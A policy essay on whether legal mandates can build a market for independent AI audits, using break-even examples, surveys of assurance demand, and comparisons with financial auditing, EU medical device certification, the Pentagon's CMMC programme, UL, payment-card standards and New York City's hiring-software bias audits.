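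Liability law can make a developer pay for some of the harm its models cause, and a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for their causes beforehand. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. But liability works poorly for the largest harms, because someone has to trace the harm to a particular model and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Insurance doesn't solve this, because it mainly covers legal liability, so premiums reflect only harms for which someone could successfully sue.

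### A laboratory that needs twelve clients

Companies that want an audit still need someone to sell them one. In another invented example, a testing laboratory spends $6 million a year on staff, computing and security, whether or not anyone hires it. Each audit costs a further $500,000 and sells for $1 million. Each client therefore contributes $500,000 towards the fixed costs, and the laboratory needs twelve clients a year to break even.

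| Clients in a year | Income from fees | Total costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $8.5 million | −$3.5 million |
| 12 | $12 million | $12 million | 0 |
| 15 | $15 million | $13.5 million | +$1.5 million |

Suppose that five companies would buy an audit voluntarily, and that a mandate would require fifteen to buy one. Without the mandate, nobody opens a laboratory, because it would lose $3.5 million a year. Without a laboratory, lawmakers have good reason not to pass the mandate, because the fifteen companies could not comply and lawmakers would have to either halt their products or suspend the law. Neither side can improve matters by acting alone. Economists call this an equilibrium, and it can last indefinitely.

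A second equilibrium is also possible with the same costs and the same people. Once the mandate is in force and the laboratory is open, the laboratory earns $1.5 million a year, which gives it a reason to stay open. Lawmakers can keep the mandate because companies can comply with it. The two equilibria differ in what lawmakers and the laboratory expect of each other, not in how good the science of testing is.

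A founder who opens the laboratory before the mandate takes effect risks losing money if it never arrives. Over a single year, the founder would gain $1.5 million with the mandate or lose $3.5 million without it, and so needs to be at least 70% confident that it will arrive. If the founder expected five good years with the mandate and could close after one bad year without it, about 32% confidence would be enough. A mandate that people expect to last is therefore much more useful to a founder than one that the next legislature might repeal.

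One auditor told Groves and colleagues, who conducted their interviews between November 2024 and February 2025, that annual audits should become mandatory in 2027, which would allow "a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". The delay would help only if prospective founders of audit firms believed the requirement would take effect on time.

In the example, lawmakers would want a mandate if a laboratory existed, but some real lawmakers oppose regulating AI whatever auditors can do.

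The example also leaves out lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, could face legal claims far larger than their fees and might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems. If this legal risk added $250,000 to the cost of each audit and the fee stayed the same, the laboratory would need 24 clients to break even, so a mandate covering fifteen companies would no longer be enough.

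### Only six customers

A mandate aimed at the most capable models might cover far fewer than fifteen companies. Suppose it covers six frontier developers. To break even, a laboratory must charge each client $500,000 plus an equal share of its $6 million in fixed costs. If one laboratory audits all six developers, it must charge each $1.5 million. If three laboratories divide them equally, each laboratory has two clients and must charge each $3.5 million. The developers' total bill rises from $9 million to $21 million because they are paying for three sets of staff and equipment instead of one.

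A mandate for frontier developers alone could produce either a monopoly or very expensive competition. A monopoly would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but nobody could compare its findings with another auditor's. With three laboratories, one that lost one of its two clients would have $6.5 million in costs and $3.5 million in income, so it might be reluctant to upset either client.

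Even the higher fee is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so price is unlikely to be what deters these developers. They could also lower the fee by buying more audits. If six developers each bought two a year, perhaps one for each major release, a single laboratory would have the twelve audits it needs at the original fee of $1 million. The laboratory could spread its costs further by also working for banks or hospitals, where the same staff and equipment suit both kinds of work.

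Because there are so few buyers, they can more easily organise without a law. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a September CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. If the companies go ahead, they will have created demand for testing without a mandate, but they will also have set up the body that tests them.

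### What people in the market report

Most of the published evidence on demand comes from people who sell assurance or want more of it. The interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study included auditors, model evaluators, people from standards bodies, and people who train or certify auditors. They overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of turning AI assurance into a profession. Most doubted that anyone could count on regulation, because governments were then moving away from it. Several expected customers to create the demand instead. One thought that large companies would insist on assurance to protect themselves from fines, and another claimed that audited AI performs better.

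The interviewees had a stake in the answers, and several nominated their own organisations to write standards or certify auditors. Their optimism about customers and their enthusiasm for mandates both deserve some discount. But the market seemed better developed in industries that were already heavily regulated. One interviewee had heard from auditors that there was a lot of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing.

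Volvo has been offered as an example of the market moving before the law. It introduced the three-point seatbelt in 1959, ran crash tests to show that it worked, and waived its patent rights. Britain required manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965. This is a good example of voluntary safety work, but the comparison with AI is weak. Someone who buys a car with a better seatbelt gets much of the benefit personally, and a crash test gives a fairly clear result. Neither is true of an audit for catastrophic risk. Even in the case of seatbelts, Britain needed a law in 1983 to make drivers wear them.

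The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several British regulators work together, interviewed assurance providers for its market review, *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Many providers said that their clients bought assurance mainly for the sake of their reputation, but that foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act were becoming more important. Groves and colleagues cite the review as evidence that demand for third-party assurance lags behind supply, but the published text contains no such finding. It describes new providers emerging to meet growing demand.

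A more direct account of weak demand appears in the Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a report from March 2026. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, concludes that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. It attributes what demand there is to regulation, liability and market expectations. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists the obstacles that the report identifies:

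- companies don't know enough about the risks of AI
- they don't know that independent assurance exists or could help
- rules differ between jurisdictions and keep changing
- developers worry about security and intellectual property
- developers have their own testers

(Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger assurance market.)

A retailer may well have skipped an audit of its chatbot because it didn't know the risks. Frontier developers publish long reports about those risks, so secrecy and confidence in their own testers are more plausible reasons for them not to commission more audits. Better publicity for auditors wouldn't do much to change either.

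Uncertainty about future rules could discourage any company from paying for assurance. Wahl describes organisations that are waiting to see what the law will require before they do. If Wahl is right, the prospect of a mandate can reduce voluntary demand, and auditors may have less business while lawmakers debate it than if nobody had proposed it.

The Partnership on AI expects insurers to increase the use of independent assurance eventually, but thinks that assurance has to develop further first. Brundage and colleagues add that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

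Jacob Pratt of the Partnership helped run a workshop on AI assurance at a standards summit in Glasgow in March 2026. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, he reports a poll in which 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Asked about remedies, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, and 41% chose greater transparency through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. People who attend such a workshop probably think more assurance is needed, so the poll mainly shows which remedies specialists prefer.

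Pratt also heard from assurers that clients request monitoring after release less often than any other service. This is more consistent with wanting a certificate in time for the launch than with wanting to know whether a system is safe, since a test from before release can quickly go out of date.

Much of this debate had already taken place by March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI accountability after receiving more than 1,400 comments. One chapter, *Required Evaluations* (2024), cites the commenter Protofect, which saw few incentives for companies to commission outside audits "unless required by law or demanded by their clients or partners". OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for some matters, including testing before release. TechNet, a trade association, considered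 mandatory third-party audits premature, and the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

NTIA supported mandatory evaluations "where warranted" and thought governments could keep the costs manageable, but it accepted that there were too few capable evaluators. Its *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that very strict rules on credentials or independence could reduce the number further, at least for a while. The same chapter cites the software company Databricks, which argued that the audit ecosystem was too immature to support a mandate. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) recommended federal support for auditors and more testing by the government itself, but left the order of these steps as "an urgent question for policymakers".

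Databricks could make much the same argument today. Supporters of a mandate would reply that the market is still immature because nobody required audits in 2024, while sceptics would say that the science was hard then and still is. The lack of progress fits both explanations.

### Would a mandate fix poor tests in law?

Customers may be right not to pay for audits if they can't yet learn much about a model from them. In that case, forcing customers to buy audits won't improve their quality.

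There is decent evidence that a lack of technical methods has held back capacity. In February 2024 Nicola Morini Bianzino, then chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, said that AI audits might look more like risk management than certification, because "I don't know technically how we would do that" (Axios, *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, 2024). EY had plenty of money and corporate clients, so a shortage of customers doesn't explain his remark. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) found that auditors still lacked robust tools and metrics.

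A more recent review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), supports the sceptics less clearly. It examined research on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. More than 66% of these audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents didn't specify a role for an auditor. The review concludes that the audits look more like evaluations than formal audits. This could be because researchers don't know how to do better, but a field in which nobody pays for audits would also produce many proposals and few audits.

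A mandate could do harm beyond wasting money. If the law specifies how to test a model, auditors train staff in that method, software companies sell tools for it, and developers learn to pass it, so all of them have a reason to resist a better one. Standards also usually take years to change, while AI changes within months. If the law leaves the method to the auditor, developers can look for the most lenient auditor, and the market for lemons returns. Either way, the public sees official certificates and may trust AI more than it should.

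Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that New York City had run into the first of these problems. Its Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software and prescribes a metric for them. The metric compares how the software treats different groups but doesn't measure its accuracy, so software could score well and still choose the wrong candidates. Some interviewees nevertheless saw the law as a useful step towards making audits normal. Others worried that even brief use of inadequate standards would turn assurance into a ritual and damage the profession's credibility.

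A mandate could also slow the development of better tests. Many of the people best able to invent them are among the few hundred who test frontier models for safety. If a law required these people to carry out routine audits by a fixed date, they would have less time for research. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that unclear methods and competition for qualified auditors can make audits slower and more expensive.

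Supporters of a mandate can answer that people learn to audit by auditing. A laboratory that carries out fifteen audits a year learns which tests break, which documents it should have requested, and where its reports confuse readers. Regular income lets it keep its staff, and a legal duty on developers may give it access it could never negotiate. Banking offers some support for this. An interviewee with an auditing background, who had worked with data scientists from finance, where checking models is an established practice, told Groves and colleagues that their expertise was useful for other kinds of AI.

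Paid work seems to make auditors better at testing for problems where they soon discover their mistakes. If an auditor reports that a model's safeguards are strong and strangers on the internet get past them within a week, the auditor learns that the tests missed something. Nobody gets such prompt feedback on a report that a model is unlikely to escape human control. An auditor could write a hundred of those reports and become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. For rare disasters, paid work would have to include research into whether the tests work, and a developer that only wants a certificate has little reason to fund that.

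Lawmakers can reduce the risk of writing a bad test into law. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting durable goals for audits while allowing the methods to change, with an oversight body to check the auditors' work. They also warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners. The providers who spoke to the DRCF warned that assurance can become a formality if rules aren't enforceable, and that regulators would struggle to enforce rules without standards. These problems make a mandate harder to write, but they don't mean lawmakers should wait until the science is finished, particularly since AI may keep changing faster than the tests.

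### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could pay three teams of auditors to answer the same question about the same model, with the same access. If the teams agreed, their methods would probably be good enough to sell, and the market would mainly lack customers. If they disagreed, more customers would mostly lead to more conflicting audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, so that lawmakers have a realistic idea of how many audits of a given quality the market could supply. Agreement wouldn't prove the teams were right, since all three could miss the same problem. A harder test would be to plant a known flaw in the model and see which teams find it.

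Auditors' responses to offers of well-paid work would also help show what limits capacity. Auditors short of customers would accept, while those short of staff would raise their prices or start a waiting list. Honest auditors without a reliable method would decline the job, or accept it and fill the report with caveats.

Older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, offer the closest available comparison. Groves and colleagues found that many of the methods for auditing these systems are reasonably well established. If immature science were the main obstacle, independent audits of them should be common in every industry. Yet Pratt describes demand for outside assurance as generally low, and audits seem to cluster where regulation is already strict. This suggests that weak demand is the main constraint for ordinary AI, although the clustering may also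 reflect that banks and hospitals have more experience of managing risk and more to lose from a mistake.

The evidence is less clear for frontier models. METR's pilot with four developers produced a useful assessment without a mandate or a fee, so some useful methods already exist that hardly anyone pays for. But those methods may not last. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If each new kind of system makes that much earlier work obsolete, auditors will have to keep paying for research as well as audits, and the fixed costs in the laboratory example will continue.

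A shortage of skilled staff may limit capacity even where customers and methods exist. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported in November that too few people had the skills for a strong regime like the one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training them could take longer than many supporters realise. If a mandate took effect before they were trained, much of the new money would go on higher salaries for people who already do this work.

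## What happened when other industries required outside checks?

The history of other industries only partly supports the idea that testing capacity follows legal requirements. In the most famous case, the auditing of American company accounts, most of the auditors were already working before the law required audits. In two recent cases, European medical devices and American defence contracting, a requirement did draw in assessors, but too slowly for the original deadlines. Fire insurers, card networks and business customers each built a large market for outside checks with only indirect help from legislators.

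### The auditors who came before the law

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, regards financial auditing as perhaps the closest analogy to AI assurance. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that before the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standardised way to check what companies claimed about their finances. Audits were common before the Acts, although standards were lacking. The economist George Benston found that accountants audited 82% of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94% by 1934.

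People with money at stake created the demand for independent audits. In the 1880s, British investors buying American breweries and railways sent accountants to inspect the books, and the London firm Price Waterhouse opened a New York office in 1890. Banks increasingly wanted to see audited accounts before they lent. New York State began licensing public accountants in 1896, and by the mid-1920s every state did. Federal taxes on income and wartime profits also enlarged the profession by giving accountants other work. In January 1933, before Congress acted, the New York Stock Exchange announced that companies applying for a listing must supply independently audited accounts.

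The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, and let investors sue the accountant if those accounts were misleading. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which later required audited accounts from listed companies every year. Congress could give companies only months to comply because most large companies already had an auditor.

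Senators considered giving the work to government auditors. At a hearing, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked him who audited the auditors.

Requiring outside checks wasn't always enough. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, didn't exist. Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts for years without checking that the stock was in the warehouses, a step the profession's customs didn't require. The profession made such checks standard in 1939. Auditors got a dedicated national overseer only in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds.

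The Securities Acts therefore suggest that a mandate can extend an existing practice to companies that have avoided it, but they are weak evidence that a mandate creates assessors. AI auditing has a few hundred people and no agreed method, so it resembles American accountancy in 1890 more than in 1933.

### Medical devices in Europe

Europe's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is a better test because the law clearly came first. The EU adopted it in 2017, partly in response to a scandal in which the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body certified its quality system. Manufacturers can't legally sell most devices in the EU without a notified body's certificate, and only the lowest-risk products are exempt.

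The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) increased demand for outside assessors while reducing their supply. It requires outside assessment for more types of device than the older directives did, and it made all notified bodies, the organizations that do these assessments, reapply for designation under stricter rules.

Only 18 bodies had their new designation in 2020. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), the number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. It has hardly risen since. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's February 2026 survey for the European Commission (2026) covered 53 bodies, though some may be designated only for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation.

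A designated body doesn't necessarily do much certifying. Team-NB is the notified bodies' trade association, and by the end of 2024 its 41 members had issued 11,292 certificates under the two regulations. That is an average of 275 each, but the median was 31, so a minority of the bodies did most of the work. Output then kept growing although the number of bodies didn't. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) gives a total of 17,260 by the end of 2025. (The figure in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* is slightly lower, at 16,453.)

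The EU repeatedly postponed the deadlines. It planned to apply the MDR from May 2020, then delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. Manufacturers could keep selling older devices under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023 the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The last deadline is now more than eleven years after the EU adopted the law.

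Even with the extra time, there is a long queue. By February 2025 manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. By October the totals were 33,175 and 17,549, as reported by Chen (2026), in *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis*. The gap had therefore shrunk only from about 16,300 to about 15,600 in eight months, although notified bodies were issuing some 670 certificates a month. If nobody sent in another application, they would need about two years to clear it. (The gap slightly overstates the queue, since it includes applications that notified bodies rejected.)

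Some manufacturers dropped products instead of waiting. RAPS, an association for specialists in regulation, cites a study by EY for the Commission which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges because of the regulations' complexity. Emergo by UL's *New data available European Commission's data dashboard* also infers that manufacturers have discontinued some older devices, because there were about 21,376 product certificates under the old directives but fewer than 18,500 written agreements for certification under the MDR. This comparison is rough because one agreement can cover several devices.

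Capacity did grow after the legal requirement, with the number of certification bodies nearly tripling in four years. But requalifying them took years, even though most already knew how to certify medical devices. Manufacturers also learned from the extensions that a deadline might move, which gives them some reason to apply late. Team-NB now expects bottlenecks under the AI Act as well.

### A hundred assessment firms for the Pentagon

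Since 2017, American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow cybersecurity standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For years the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. When its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the standards, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

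The Pentagon had announced its remedy, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2019. Private firms would assess these contractors every three years, and those without a certificate couldn't win the relevant contracts. Immature science wasn't much of an obstacle, because the programme relies on 110 existing security requirements, which assessors check by reading policies and technical records, interviewing staff and testing some of the controls.

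The timetable slipped anyway. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version, so the Pentagon announced a simpler one in November 2021. It finished the main rule in October 2024 and began requiring self-assessments in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to follow in November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them on 13 July. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment and only about 100 assessors could provide one, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

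Davies's 100 assessors were organisations, and each employs or hires several people. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, counted 92 authorised organisations and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. By August 2026 there were over 110 organisations and over 1,100 individuals, according to the programme's accreditation body, Cyber AB (2026). Estimates of how many companies they would have to assess also vary. ExecutiveGov reported about 80,000. The federal agency for small businesses, SBA (2026), used a figure of over 120,000, which seems to include companies that could have assessed themselves.

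Davies's conclusion holds even with the more favourable numbers. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people make about 370 teams. To assess 80,000 companies once every three years, each team would have to do more than 70 assessments a year. Together, the teams had certified about 2,000 companies since early 2025. Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the original plan would have reached full scale, but most of the shortage would have occurred before then.

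Many assessors had too little work. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that companies were using less than 10% of the available assessment capacity because so few of them were ready. ISI sells advice to contractors and so benefits from this diagnosis, but it fits the programme's history. DefenseScoop reports that some contractors put off preparing because the programme took years to start. This delay left assessors who had trained early without work and set up a later rush for assessments.

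The Pentagon's procedures further slowed the supply of assessors. Assessors had to pass a government background investigation, which Cyber AB says takes several months, and a Pentagon team had to inspect each assessment organisation before it could start work. In December 2025, 14 organisations had passed the inspection but lacked final authorisation, and another 14 were waiting to be inspected. GAO found that officials had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The officials considered a shortage outside their control and thought they could manage it by granting waivers, which GAO warned might undermine the whole programme.

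Still, the number of certified assessors grew by about three-quarters between December and August. People seem to train for this work once they believe a deadline will hold.

Cost was the other reason for the suspension. SBA estimated that a small company needing an outside assessment could spend up to $593,800 in total. The Pentagon had estimated that the assessment itself would cost about $102,000, with only about $31,000 of that going to the assessor. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from security measures that contractors should have adopted years ago. SBA's estimate for a company that could assess itself was still $388,600. Some of the opposition to outside assessments was aimed at the rules they would have enforced.

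The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October. Meanwhile, contractors are assessing themselves again, with occasional government checks.

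The people who had built the assessment firms are in a worse position. They had already waited through about three years of rulemaking, and Cyber AB warned that they couldn't survive another wait like that unless existing certificates kept their value and assessments continued. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking. Anyone thinking of opening an AI testing laboratory before a mandate exists could reasonably take this as a warning.

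### Fire insurers, card networks and business customers

Fire insurers paid for burnt buildings, so they had a financial reason to find out which electrical goods started fires. In 1893 they had William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year insurers funded a small laboratory for him, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903, and within a few years its inspectors were visiting factories whose products carried its label. Getting from the first tests to a working certification system took roughly a decade.

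No general law required manufacturers to have their products tested by UL. But insurers could charge more for a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it, so builders and shopkeepers pressed manufacturers to do so. With no national deadline, UL could add products as it learned to test them. Law reinforced the system later, as cities adopted the insurers' electrical code and federal workplace rules came to require equipment approved by recognised laboratories.

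Card networks moved faster because they could set deadlines. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a common set of rules for anyone handling card data. They imposed it by contract, through the banks that process merchants' payments. The largest merchants needed a detailed annual assessment, usually by an approved outside firm, while small shops mostly filled in a questionnaire, which kept the demand for skilled assessors manageable.

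Most large merchants still missed the first deadline, in mid-2005. In December 2006 Visa offered banks $20 million in incentives and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that failed to comply. According to Visa, about three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they met the standard by the end of 2007. Security consultants already knew how to do most of the work, so the card networks mainly had to approve and train them.

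Passing an assessment didn't guarantee security. Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, passed one in 2008, the same year criminals stole about 130 million card numbers from it. Visa later maintained that no company had been fully compliant at the time it was breached. Even if that is true, a certificate issued months earlier doesn't show whether a company is still compliant. Merchants also choose and pay their own assessors, and in an experiment in Gujarat, the same arrangement distorted pollution audits.

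SOC 2 reports spread with even less central direction. In these reports, an accountant gives an opinion on the security controls of a company that handles other people's data and, if the company wishes, on its controls for matters such as privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced the report around 2011. Many business customers now ask for one before they hand over data, and a software start-up without one may lose the sale.

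Accountants could supply these reports quickly because they had been issuing a similar one since 1992. Demand for the earlier report had jumped after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies assess their financial controls, including outsourced ones. So even this apparently voluntary market grew partly because of an older legal requirement. The reports are now useful to more than the original customers. Cyber AB, for example, suggests that the Pentagon could give weight to a cloud provider's SOC 2 report, if it covers the right things, instead of requiring a separate federal authorisation.

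### What applies to frontier AI

In all six cases someone could turn away a company that hadn't passed. It was much easier for some of them than for others.

| Outside check | Who could turn a company away | What it cost them to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The New York Stock Exchange, then the SEC | One listing among hundreds |
| Medical device certificate | EU member states | Devices that patients might need |
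| CMMC certificate | The Pentagon | Suppliers, some of them hard to replace |
| UL label | Fire insurers | One customer's premiums |
| Payment-card assessment | Card networks, through merchants' banks | Fees from one merchant |
| SOC 2 report | Business customers | The trouble of finding another supplier |

The longest postponements came where strict enforcement would have deprived the public or the government of something it badly needed. Frontier AI looks similar. If only six developers make the most capable models, a government that turns one away loses a large share of its options, and the developer knows this. A customer choosing an ordinary chatbot has many more alternatives, so they could more easily insist on a certificate.

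Having few clients can also make a requirement easier to introduce. Even on the lower estimate, the Pentagon had about 700 companies for every assessment organisation, whereas frontier AI probably has more specialist evaluators than frontier developers. A law covering six developers could therefore start with existing evaluators, if it required no more than they can do.

AI also changes much faster than anything these assessors had to check. Fathom points out that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books, and a product tester examines an object that behaves much the same from day to day. Defence contractors' computer networks are a closer comparison, but even they change too quickly for CMMC. A contractor that significantly changes a certified network must pay for another complete assessment. Cyber AB complains that this discourages contractors from improving their security. The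 same rule could do more damage in AI, where a developer might delay a useful update to its biology safeguards. Cyber AB wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed, with continuous monitoring between assessments.

Rules can go out of date too. NIST revised its security requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version. Officials at Cyber AB and its training body told GAO that they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after a rule change. Many AI tests would be obsolete by then.

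The fire insurers' role seems the hardest to fill for AI. Fires were frequent, so insurers could compare losses, learn which products caused them and adjust premiums. Card networks could likewise count fraudulent payments. A few insurers now sell cover for AI failures, but they have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. For catastrophic risks, a government or a very large customer would probably have to require audits without such evidence.

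Fathom thinks that older professions' institutions, such as accreditation, independence rules and clear liability, would transfer well to AI, but that most of their technical methods wouldn't. The European and American cases suggest that work on accreditation should start long before any deadline. In both cases, officials lost time approving assessors, even though many of the assessors already knew the work and, in the Pentagon's case, had a finished standard to apply.

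## What did the first compulsory audits of algorithms produce?

Two laws have required outside audits of algorithms for long enough to judge the results. New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to pay for annual bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act. Auditors appeared quickly in both places, partly because neither law made them wait for official approval, which had delayed European medical devices and the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, but the audits were mostly disappointing.

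### The calculation New York requires

For software that decides which applicants advance, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group rate. Suppose the software advances 60 of 200 men and 39 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 26%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.26/0.30, or about 0.87.

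American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the software if it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

If the software gives applicants a score, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can mislead, because women and men could be equally likely to beat the median while nearly all the highest scores went to men. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then see very few women.

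Almost anyone can be the auditor under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires no exam or licence. The auditor must be impartial, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

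### How employers can decide the law doesn't apply

The law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

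An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a CV 30% each, but not if it gives each of the three a third. An applicant can't see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's assessment of them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023 the students searched employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs open at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

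The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. A company with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have an audit it won't publish. They called this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

One company told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that employers were avoiding the tools. It is unclear whether this benefits applicants, since nobody has to audit the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

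Employers have a good reason to keep a bad audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The researchers couldn't prove that employers were publishing only the good results, but that seems the most likely explanation.

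### What the New York audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool for a particular position. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half.

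Eleven auditors in sixteen months is a decent response to a new kind of law, but the 44 published reports average only four per auditor. Unpublished audits would raise that average, but a firm would still struggle to support itself on this work alone. A mandate that companies can easily avoid gives auditors far fewer clients than its wording suggests.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering results. One low ratio among dozens is enough for an audit to be counted. Missing data was the more serious problem, since 83% of the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

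A fairly small gap in the data can change an impact ratio a great deal. Suppose 50 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, it would have advanced 39 of 200 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.48. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that in the worst case, which is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed the missing applicants came from the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

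Some audits contained hardly any evidence. The rules let auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the software treats anyone.

Real data can mislead too, because the rules let auditors pool applicants from several employers that use the same software. An employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for also appearing to combine different jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for office jobs, and the software advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. For warehouse jobs, with the same number of applicants, it advances 30 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 for each job but a perfect 1.0 when the auditor combines them.

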